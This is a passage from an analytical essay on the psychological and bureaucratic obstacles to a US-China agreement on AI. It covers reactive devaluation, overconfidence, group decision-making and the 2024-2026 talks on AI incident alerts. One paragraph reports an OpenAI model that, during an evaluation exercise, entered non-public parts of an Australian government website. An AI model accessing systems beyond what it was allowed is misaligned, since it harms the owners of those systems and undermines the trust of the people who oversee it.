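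The effect also appears among people who live with a conflict. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies of how Israelis judged compromise proposals. Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace plan less favourably when they thought the Palestinians had written it. In the next study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it.

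Political divisions within a country had a similar effect. Maoz and colleagues showed participants a proposal and said it came from Israel's dovish government. Jewish hawks and Arab participants both thought it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. An American negotiator might therefore face suspicion at home from members of the other party as well as from people who distrust China.

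The third study considered whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on who wrote it. This could matter for an AI agreement, which would have to define phrases such as "large training run" or "reasonable access for inspectors". A reader who distrusts the author may assume each phrase hides a loophole.

Some devaluation is sensible, because a rival knows more than we do about why it made an offer. If a proposal's value is unclear, the rival's enthusiasm is a reason for caution. The American pedestrians could hardly have worked out for themselves how the cuts would affect the military balance. The 46-point gap between Reagan and Gorbachev therefore combines reasonable caution with bias, and the experiment can't separate them. The effect may also depend on the dispute, since a later experiment on a case involving the United States and China did not reproduce it.

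When negotiators do discount a proposal because a rival made it, even a small discount can prevent an agreement, because loss aversion has already narrowed the range of deals they will accept. Suppose a deal costs the United States 10 and brings it 30, which is more than the 25 it needs to feel compensated. If officials discount the benefits by a fifth because Beijing drafted the deal, the 30 becomes 24 and they turn it down.

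### Overconfidence and the planning fallacy

A government will also reject a reasonable deal if it expects to do better by racing. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured how confident national security officials are in their own judgement. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners took surveys at four military colleges. They estimated the chances that statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

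Statements that the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 57 percent of the time. The officials were fairly good at telling more likely statements from less likely ones, but about 68 percent of them scored worse than they would have by answering "50 percent" to every question. They were especially prone to believing false statements. Friedman suggests that this tendency could help explain exaggerated threats and exaggerated hopes of victory.

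These were quick answers to a survey, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. When David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, they found that the analysts were underconfident. Friedman argues that first impressions still matter because they anchor later analysis, and that senior officials often rely on them. The survey included no Chinese officials.

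Overconfidence appears to make people more aggressive. Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues (2006) recruited people around Cambridge, Massachusetts, to play a wargame for money. Before the game, the players ranked themselves against the others. In each of six rounds they divided their country's wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash, and chose whether to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. Most overestimated how well they would do. Those who attacked without provocation were especially overconfident, though this was statistically significant only for men.

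Overconfidence could have the same effect on a race to build AI. Suppose, using the payoffs from Abraham and colleagues' model, that the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 2. An agreement to share the benefits equally would give each country 6. If racing costs each country 1 and the two are evenly matched, a race is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 5,

so both should prefer the agreement. But if each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, the race seems to be worth

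0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 = 6.6,

and both refuse to share. Their estimates add up to 140 percent, so at least one of them must be wrong.

*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) applies this research to nuclear-armed leaders. Weather forecasters make good short-term predictions partly because they quickly find out when they are wrong. Leaders get no such feedback on their judgments about nuclear crises or untested military technology. McDermott worries most about leaders with few institutional constraints, who tend to have risen by trusting their instincts and who choose advisers for loyalty over competence. The risk of conflict rises if rival leaders each believe their own technology is superior.

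A related error is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take and how much it will cost. McDermott's example is Vladimir Putin, who expected to win the war in Ukraine within three days. In experiments, people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but not how long other people's will. The teams running two equally advanced AI programmes might therefore each expect to finish first. McDermott knew the outcomes when choosing the examples of leaders, so the examples don't show how common these errors are.

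Overconfidence may also have advantages. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Disagreement Case Study*, argues that biases evolved because they help people signal resolve and ability, and that nations might be better off with them. Kahneman and Renshon replied that a bias suited to small prehistoric bands need not suit a world with nuclear weapons. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, used a computer model to explore the idea that overconfidence helps states bluff opponents and profit from risky opportunities. Even if overconfidence helps a state beat its rivals, it can't protect that state from a danger they all share.

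### Why a shared danger may fail to motivate

People's concern about a disaster does not grow in proportion to its size. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope neglect. The effect is much weaker in prospect theory, where a loss 100 times as large would still feel about 58 times as bad.

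Similar results appear with human lives. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and extinction. Most thought the difference between the first two was greater than the difference between the last two, but many changed their minds when asked to consider the long-term future that extinction would prevent. Whether their first answer was a mistake depends on how much future generations matter, but that answer suggests that the word "extinction" doesn't by itself make a treaty seem much more urgent.

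A vivid story can make a danger seem more likely. The psychologist Scott Plous found that people rated a nuclear war following a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union as more likely than a nuclear war from any cause, which is logically impossible. Officials can easily picture a rival getting ahead in AI, but there is no agreed story of how AI would escape human control. McDermott fears that even the danger of nuclear weapons is becoming harder to picture as the people who remember Hiroshima and Nagasaki die.

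Other findings suggest that officials won't necessarily underestimate an unlikely catastrophe. People tend to overestimate risks that are unfamiliar or that fill them with dread, and McDermott includes AI among the unfamiliar ones. Prospect theory also holds that people give too much weight to small probabilities, which is one reason they buy insurance.

Distant dangers are easier to ignore. A government that discounts the future at 10 percent a year values a harm of 100 at 15 if it is 20 years away, but at 83 if it is two years away. Discounting therefore explains inaction well only among officials who think the danger is distant. Those who expect it soon may still put off acting, because the losses from restraint are certain and immediate. Most people would rather take a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 than a sure loss of $900. Similarly, a government convinced that it would lose the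 lead by pausing might gamble on racing, particularly if it thought disaster was likely in either case.

Officials may also engage in motivated reasoning, demanding less evidence for conclusions they like than for those they don't. Early supporters of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, argued that it was worth the risk despite its technical problems. Crashes later killed more than 60 people. An official who wants to win the AI race has a similar motive to believe that engineers will solve the safety problems in time.

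Expert disagreement makes this easier, because officials can usually find a respectable estimate that supports what they already want to do. The most ambitious attempt to resolve the disagreement was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and 80 experts on AI and other dangers. The organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

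The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12 percent and 2.1 percent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced much faster than participants expected. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's follow-up study found no clear connection between how accurate participants' near-term forecasts had been and how dangerous they thought AI was.

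In surveys, AI researchers have also changed their expected dates for advanced AI more than their estimates of its danger. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In the group's 2023 survey, that date had moved to 2047. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 5 percent in both surveys, though researchers still disagreed about the size of the danger.

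This disagreement could determine which game a government thinks it is playing. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country gains 2 by accelerating against a cautious rival if first place is worth 10 and second place 2. Suppose both governments count extinction as a loss of 500 on the same scale, and accelerating would add the whole of the tournament's estimated risk. At the experts' 3 percent, accelerating brings each country an expected loss of 15, so they are in an assurance game with a trust threshold of only 13 percent. At the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the expected loss is 1.9, slightly less than the gain, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that chose the lower figure because it wanted to race would be engaging in motivated reasoning, but another could reach the same figure by weighing the evidence honestly.

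## Whether leaders, advisers and groups correct these errors

Most of the people in these experiments decided alone and were not responsible for the result. Experienced officials would decide on an AI agreement, and they would argue about it first. Many political scientists have therefore assumed that individual errors cancel out before they affect policy. If this "aggregation" objection is right, the biases found in experiments explain little about what states do.

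### When errors cancel out

Discussion can remove errors that differ from person to person. Suppose the evidence supports 80 percent confidence that a rival will honour a limit on AI, and five officials put the figure at 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90 percent. Their average is 80 percent, which matches the evidence. But if all five also read an ambiguous move as hostile and lower their estimates by 25 points, the average falls to 55 percent, below the two-thirds threshold in the illustrative game. Adding more officials with the same habit wouldn't correct the error.

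Voting can make a shared error more common. If five people choose independently and each has a 60 percent chance of choosing the wrong option, the majority will be wrong 68 percent of the time. If each has a 40 percent chance, that falls to 32 percent. The psychologists Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer concluded in 1996 that groups are not generally more or less biased than individuals. Which is more biased depends on several things, including how strong the bias is and above all how the group reaches its decision.

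A group might still do well if one member knows better and persuades the rest, but groups tend to spend their time discussing facts that everyone already knows. For example, an official who had visited Chinese AI laboratories might never mention what worried the engineers there.

In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis described groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group care more about agreeing than about being right. Closeness alone doesn't cause groupthink, and Fitzsimmons lists other conditions in a conference paper, such as the lack of any norm that makes the group search thoroughly for information. The political scientist Alexander George proposed a remedy called multiple advocacy, in which advisers with different views debate on roughly equal terms. Saunders objects in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) that this balance can be unrealistic because advisers differ in power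 and influence.

### An experiment with 771 groups

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of the aggregation objection. Of its 3,987 participants, 760 made decisions alone and the rest formed 771 groups averaging just over four members. Some groups had a leader, while in others all members were equal. Everyone was given three tasks, each designed to reveal a different bias.

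Participants in one task chose between a sure outcome and a gamble, with the same outcomes described to some as gains and to others as losses. Both individuals and groups took more risks when the outcomes were described as losses. Discussion did not significantly weaken this effect, whether or not the group had a leader.

Another task tested intentionality bias, which the philosopher Joshua Knobe showed in 2003 to be stronger for harmful side effects than for helpful ones. When a company chairman in a story ignored a warning that a new programme would harm the environment, 82 percent of people said he had harmed it intentionally. When the programme would help the environment and the chairman was equally indifferent, only 23 percent said he had helped it intentionally. Kertzer and colleagues found that groups showed as much of this bias as individuals did. If a chip ban closed a foreign hospital,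 five officials discussing it might therefore be no better than one at recognising that the closure was an accident.

The last task, on reactive devaluation, had a different result. Participants judged a trade proposal that came from either the American or the Chinese side. Neither individuals nor groups with a leader rated the proposal lower when it was Chinese. Only some of the groups of equals showed the bias. This is little evidence about whether groups correct reactive devaluation, since the individuals had no bias to correct. Discussion may have created the bias in those groups, but the study made so many comparisons that the result could also be due to chance.

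More diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that, for biases like these, combining individuals into groups is less of a problem for psychological theories than critics have argued. *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (Harvard Gazette, 2022) says that a committee would "possibly" have invaded Ukraine as Vladimir Putin did. Kertzer told the Gazette that group deliberation was unlikely to reduce this kind of risk-taking.

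The participants in the 771 groups were ordinary citizens who had never met. They had no staff to check facts, and nobody would hold them to account for a bad decision. Longer and better organised discussion may work better. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) brought together more than 500 American voters for a long weekend of deliberation on five national issues. Compared with a control group, the voters became much less polarised in their views on policy and their feelings about the other party. That experiment measured opinions rather than biases, so it doesn't contradict the results from the 771 groups, but it suggests that a government could get more from discussion than those groups did.

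### How groups respond to a rival's signals

A government that opens a data centre to foreign inspectors hopes to change minds abroad, and groups may be harder to convince than individuals. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues (2025) asked individuals and groups to judge an adversary's resolve, or willingness to stand firm in a dispute. Groups gave higher initial estimates and revised them less in response to new information, even though some of it consisted of costly signals, which are actions with drawbacks that would deter a bluffing state.

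The experiment doesn't show that groups are too hawkish, because resolve is different from hostility, and a government that overestimates a rival's resolve might make concessions to avoid a fight. The groups' slowness to revise their beliefs is more worrying for AI talks. If a committee is as slow to accept reassurance, a rival would have to do more to earn its trust than the evidence justifies.

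Reassurance also works best on people who hardly need it. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) ran two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Those who needed the least reassurance about Iran were the most likely to change their beliefs in response to its costly signals, so the signals drove opinions further apart. Similarly, Chinese concessions on AI might convince American doves but not hawks, which would bring an agreement no closer if it needed the hawks' consent.

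### Do experienced officials do better?

These results would matter less if officials thought very differently from the public. Kertzer's 2022 article compared 162 pairs of results from experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and ordinary people. The two groups differed less in how they made decisions than political scientists tend to assume. They also hold different opinions on foreign policy, but much of that difference arises because elites are a different mix of people, not because they have special expertise.

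Elected politicians may be more prone than citizens to some of these errors. Lior Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision problems to politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their responses with those of citizens. The politicians' attitude to risk depended heavily on whether a problem described gains or losses. They were also more inclined than citizens to stick with a failing policy after spending money on it. This tendency could make governments reluctant to limit AI projects they have already paid for.

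Brad LeVeck, Emilie Hafner-Burton, David Victor and colleagues (2014) recruited 102 policy and business elites with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. They played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A purely self-interested player would accept any offer above zero. The elites were more likely than students or the general public to reject low offers, and the more experienced elites made higher demands.

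Such demands could eliminate settlements that both sides would prefer to a conflict. In the earlier example of two states contesting something worth 100, war was worth 50 to one and 30 to the other, so many divisions were better than war for both. If their negotiators thought anything less than 60 and 45 was insulting, no division would satisfy both. However, experienced negotiators may have learned that accepting one poor offer invites another, so refusing poor offers could earn them more over a career even if it loses money in a single game.

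Other results from the same research programme are more encouraging. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck, Victor and James Fowler asked 92 American policy elites and 509 students about international trade agreements. People who were better at anticipating other players' moves were more willing to ratify an agreement, and this skill made about twice as much difference as adding a way to enforce the agreement. Saunders, summarising this work, says that experienced elites tend to be more strategic and cooperative, but experience is also associated with overconfidence.

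Expertise also transfers badly from one subject to another. Chess masters, for example, lose most of their advantage over weaker players in remembering a board when the pieces are placed randomly. A diplomat who spent 20 years on nuclear weapons would know a lot about inspections, but much less about whether a company could hide the training of an AI model.

Even within foreign policy, experience may matter less than outlook. Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon (2018) ran an experiment with members of Israel's parliament. How credible these politicians found a costly signal depended on their general views about foreign policy, not on their military or political experience.

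### Hawkish advisers and experienced presidents

Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used biographical details such as party, education and military service to estimate how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was. Their statistical model was trained on surveys in which Cold War foreign-policy leaders gave both their backgrounds and their views on using force.

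Presidential advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 percent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than those at the 20th percentile. Hawks talked more about threats and violence, while doves talked more about diplomacy and the adversary's interests. A meeting with few doves might therefore fail to correct the misreadings described earlier, for example by never considering whether China was building data centres out of fear.

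The advice seems to have affected policy. The meetings produced 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force. With other factors held constant, moving from the least to the most hawkish set of advisers tripled the expected number of conflictual decisions per meeting, from 0.14 to 0.42. The president's own hawkishness made no consistent difference, although eight presidents are too few to be sure.

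Hawkish presidents might have appointed hawkish advisers, or presidents who already wanted a confrontation might have invited hawks to meetings. Jost and colleagues tried to rule out these explanations by comparing meetings within the same administration and controlling for the topics on the agenda. They also found that advisers' hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, which would be odd if presidents chose advisers who shared their views. The study is observational, so circumstances that both brought hawks into meetings and made conflict more likely could explain some of the effect.

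In a sample of these meetings that the researchers read closely, 64 percent included some form of debate, and presidents asked for information or advice in about a third of their contributions. Groupthink therefore does not describe most of the meetings well. In a 2023 draft of the article, Jost and colleagues add that advisers dissented more often when their hawkishness differed greatly from the president's. Even with this debate, the balance of hawks and doves among the advisers influenced the decision.

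This is strong evidence that individual outlooks survive policymaking, but weaker evidence that errors do. A hawk may be right about an adversary, and the records do not show which of the 702 conflictual decisions were mistakes.

Saunders argues that advisers' biases do the most damage under an inexperienced president. Experienced presidents know what to ask, so their advisers prepare more carefully and find it harder to pass off a guess as a fact. Experienced presidents can also delegate without losing control, and they hear a wider range of views. Inexperienced presidents are more easily drawn to options that appear certain.

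The main evidence is a comparison of the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Several of the same people advised both presidents, including Dick Cheney and Colin Powell, but George H. W. Bush had far more foreign-policy experience than George W. Bush. Saunders concludes that the father's experience restrained these advisers and the son's inexperience made their biases worse. *President Bush and the Invasion of Iraq* (Pfiffner, 2018) describes how the younger Bush consulted advisers fully before attacking Afghanistan in 2001 but decided on Iraq piecemeal over more than a year. The same inexperienced president made both decisions, so experience can't be the whole explanation.

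Jost and colleagues checked Saunders's idea against their own records and found that hawkish advisers had just as much influence under experienced presidents as under inexperienced ones. The two findings could both be right, because Jost and colleagues counted conflictual decisions, while Saunders was interested in how well presidents judged and reduced the risks of a war. An experienced president could be just as willing to fight and still plan for what might go wrong. In AI policy, such a president might race as readily as a novice but put more effort into safety testing and a hotline to Beijing.

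### Whether some biases are useful

Dominic Johnson, one of the researchers behind the wargame on overconfidence, doubts that all these tendencies need correcting. In *Strategic Instincts* (2020), Johnson argues that overconfidence, the attribution error and favouritism towards one's own group evolved because they were useful and can still help states. Confidence kept George Washington fighting a much stronger Britain. In the 1930s Winston Churchill correctly attributed Hitler's conduct to his character, while Neville Chamberlain gave too much weight to Germany's circumstances. Johnson accepts that the same instincts can go too far.

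In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer report four studies, including an experiment with time pressure and an analysis of texts by Cold War officials. They found that people tend to favour retaliation and standing firm when they rely on intuition, and diplomacy when they think carefully. They suggest that the intuitive response was well suited to the conflicts in which humans evolved.

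The case for a suspicious instinct depends on the costs of different errors. A smoke alarm should go off too often, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a missed fire can kill. Let *T* be the cost of trusting a rival that cheats, and *D* the cost of suspecting one that would have kept its word. If *p* is the probability that the rival will restrain itself, suspicion is the better policy when

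(1 − *p*)*T* > *pD*,

or *p* < *T* / (*T* + *D*). In the illustrative assurance game, *T* is 2 and *D* is 1, which gives the familiar threshold of two-thirds. The threshold therefore already allows for the danger of being cheated. A government that also lowers its estimate of *p* to be on the safe side counts that danger twice. Johnson could reply that leaders don't calculate thresholds, and that a suspicious instinct is a rough substitute.

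That substitute works only while false alarms do little harm. If trusting a cheat causes a loss of 20 and needless suspicion causes a loss of 1, a government should trust its rival only when it is more than 95 percent confident that the rival isn't cheating. But needless suspicion about AI could start a race that neither country wanted. If that race added the expected loss of 15 from the earlier extinction example, the loss from needless suspicion would rise to 16, and the threshold would fall to 20/36, or about 56 percent. The extinction risk doesn't add to the loss from trusting a cheat in this example, because a cheating rival would create that risk whatever the government did.

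Past success is also poor evidence that an instinct is sound if failure is permanent. If a bold policy carried a 5 percent chance of ruin each time it was tried, about 36 percent of groups would survive 20 attempts. The survivors would have reason to praise boldness and would pass it on. An uncontrolled superintelligence could ruin every country at once, including cautious ones.

Yet falling behind could be permanent too. If a cheating rival could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else for good, *T* might be 100 instead of 20, and the threshold would rise to 86 percent. A government that was 70 percent confident that its rival would cooperate would then be right to race, although it would be right to cooperate if *T* were 20.

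## Ministries, domestic approval and the US-China talks on AI

Even a president who understood a rival correctly would need other people to carry out an agreement on AI. Ministries would have to supply inspectors and share information, and legislators, generals or companies might be able to block the agreement.

### Why governments don't act as one

The political scientist Graham Allison gave the best-known account of this problem in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis. He observed that people usually explain a government's actions as if one rational person had chosen them, and he offered two other ways of explaining them.

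The organisational-process model treats a government as a loose collection of large organisations that mostly follow their own routines. Leaders can start these routines or hold them back, but can't quickly replace them. In 1962, for example, Soviet crews laid out missile sites in Cuba much as they did at home, and American analysts recognised the pattern in photographs.

The bureaucratic-politics model treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials. Because officials have different jobs, they notice different problems and have different things to lose, which is usually summarized as "where you stand depends on where you sit". The bargaining may produce a policy that none of them would have chosen alone.

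President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 is a possible example. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed actions by other parts of the American government around that time. The State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite imagery that had helped Iran strike American forces, and the Treasury sanctioned refineries that bought Iranian oil. Trump's science adviser accused Chinese entities of stealing AI from American companies on an industrial scale. Two days before Trump arrived, prosecutors made public their case against a California mayor whom they accused of working illegally for Beijing.

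These could be four offices working to separate timetables, as Allison's models suggest. A Chinese official who assumed that one person was in charge would see a campaign. But the White House may have wanted to put pressure on Beijing before the talks, and we can't tell which it was from a list of actions. We would need to know whether anyone in the White House had approved the timing.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that presidents choose the heads of their agencies and decide whom to listen to, so blaming the bureaucracy excuses them too easily. On this view, an agency that keeps undermining a negotiation probably does so because the president doesn't mind enough to stop it.

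### Agreements that have to pass at home

In a 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiators as playing two games at once, one with the foreign government and one with the people at home whose consent the deal needs. He called all the agreements that a government could get accepted at home its win-set. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

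Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many data-centre inspections each must accept in a year. The American president would accept anything from 4 to 12, and the Chinese leader anything up to 8, so the two leaders could settle on any number from 4 to 8. But the Senate wants at least 6, to catch cheating, and China's army will allow no more than 5, to protect its secrets. The American win-set is now 6 to 12 and the Chinese one is 0 to 5, so no number is acceptable to both sides.

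A domestic veto can also help a negotiator. An American negotiator who can truthfully say that the Senate would reject any agreement with fewer than 6 inspections may get 6. But Beijing can't easily check the claim, and China's negotiators have the same reason to exaggerate what their army will refuse. This is Fearon's problem of private information again, this time about domestic politics.

Who could block an AI agreement depends on what it requires. The examples below are guesses based on each body's responsibilities, not known positions.

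| Possible agreement | Who could block it in the United States | Who could block it in China |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | The president and the military | Xi Jinping and the military |
| Alerts about serious AI incidents | Agencies or companies unwilling to reveal a failure | Regulators, security services or companies unwilling to reveal one |
| Shared tests before release | The Commerce Department, AI companies | The internet regulator, AI companies |
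| Limits on training, with inspections | The Senate (if it is a treaty), the military, intelligence agencies | The Party leadership, the military, security services |
| Limits on training in return for more American chips | Congress, the Commerce Department | Officials who want China to rely on its own chips |

A US treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always defeat one. A president can avoid this vote by making an executive agreement, but that promise is less credible because the next president can abandon it, as Trump did in 2018 with the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Xi faces no equivalent of the Senate, which should make China's win-set (the range of agreements that could win domestic approval) larger, but also means that little would stop him from reversing a promise later.

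Putnam distinguished deliberate cheating from involuntary defection, in which a government intends to keep its word but can't. Washington might sincerely promise to warn Beijing about dangerous incidents, then fail to report one because a company had hidden it from US officials. Beijing would struggle to tell this from deliberate cheating.

Domestic divisions sometimes help governments reach an agreement. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to the world level. Putnam found that each policy already had supporters inside its own government, who needed foreign pressure to win the argument at home. American officials who want stricter testing of AI models could use a deal with China in the same way.

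### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

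That November, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments recorded this in separate accounts of the meeting, with no means of checking compliance, although Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, describes it as a signed agreement. The promise was easy to make because hardly anyone in either country wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war, so almost no one had reason to veto it.

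Talks resumed under Trump through a different channel. On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations. They also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), chip export controls were not on the agenda.

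Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own list of results. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has three sentences on AI. The two countries would establish an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November 2026, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The American version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical, except that the next exchange would take place "by" November and AI is called "super intelligence (SI)", the Trump administration's preferred name for it.

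These texts are the firmest evidence of what the governments agreed in Washington. More specific details come only from officials' speeches and interviews. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the United States expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology, but the Chinese list includes neither topic.

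Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reported that Trump said both leaders thought at least minimal guardrails on AI were positive. Asked what "minimal" meant, Trump replied that they hadn't gone into definitions.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in several ways. He said at one point that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that the rule covers only major military operations. An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for a human would break the first version but might comply with the second. It is unclear from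 the interview which version Xi accepted, or whether he would describe the conversation in the same way.

It is unclear whether the formal dialogue met in November as planned. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it by 17 November. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, a caption in Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. Bessent had said before the summit that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington might count their conversation as the promised exchange.

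Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They would also have to decide there what to do about their tariff truce, which will expire on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That would leave them less time to discuss AI.

### What the incident channel still lacks

By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

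An incident from June 2026 shows how hard it may be to set a threshold for notification. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records. It isn't obvious that the United States should tell China about this, because the model did little apparent harm and the website belonged to a third country. But China would have wanted to know about a model that can break into one government's website, since it might break into another's.

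*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state-media commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), quotes people close to the Chinese negotiating team as saying that time was very short in September, so specific problems were left for November. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the two countries to agree first on which situations are major risks and which model behaviour is a serious loss of control. They would then have to agree on deadlines for alerts, what information to share, and what to do if a government failed to report.

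Even under clear rules, officials and companies would have reasons to hide accidents. A state may gain little by hiding one, but the official responsible could lose their job and the company could lose customers. Alerts may also be hard to believe. If Chinese software broke into an American power company and the Chinese government called it an accident, American officials would have to consider that a deliberate attacker would say the same thing.

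### Who speaks for each government

The Treasury probably leads for the United States because it already had a working channel to Beijing. A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the September discussion of AI took place under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations, which Bessent and He Lifeng were already leading. The organisational-process model would predict this, since adding a subject to an existing meeting is easier than setting up a new meeting.

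The arrangement has advantages, since trade negotiators can offer something in return for a concession on AI, and Bessent evidently has access to the president. However, if the tariff truce collapsed, the AI talks could collapse too. The Treasury also doesn't test AI models. Werbach notes that American work on evaluating AI has gone through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Bessent would therefore need another department's experts to deliver the exchange on testing.

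That department also restricts chip exports to China, and chip companies lobby to shape the rules. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it moved to tighten those restrictions, including on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities rent. Bessent had publicly described differences between the Treasury and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions. After Shenzhen, he played down these differences and said officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions.

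Bureaucratic politics would explain these differences well, because a treasury secretary has to keep trade talks going and a commerce secretary has to answer for the chips that reach China. But the timing of the new restrictions doesn't show that Commerce was trying to spoil the summit. They followed a scandal over spying allegations involving a Chinese national and the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which would have put any administration under pressure to look firm.

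It is harder to tell from outside who is responsible in Beijing. The Foreign Ministry led the Geneva delegation in 2024, but He Lifeng led the New York talks, and the Commerce Ministry spoke publicly about them afterwards. On 8 October 2026 a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson told the reporter to ask the "competent department" without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The Foreign Ministry may have lost responsibility for the talks, or it may only have wanted to avoid committing itself to a date. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, supervises the assessments that chatbots need for a licence, so it probably knows more about Chinese models than either ministry does.

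Neither the US Treasury nor China's trade officials have authority over the armed forces. The Chinese list of results from Washington mentions a planned memorandum on military crisis communication, but as a separate matter for the two militaries. A runaway AI agent inside a military network would concern both the Treasury and trade officials' channel and the military one, and someone would have to decide which to use.

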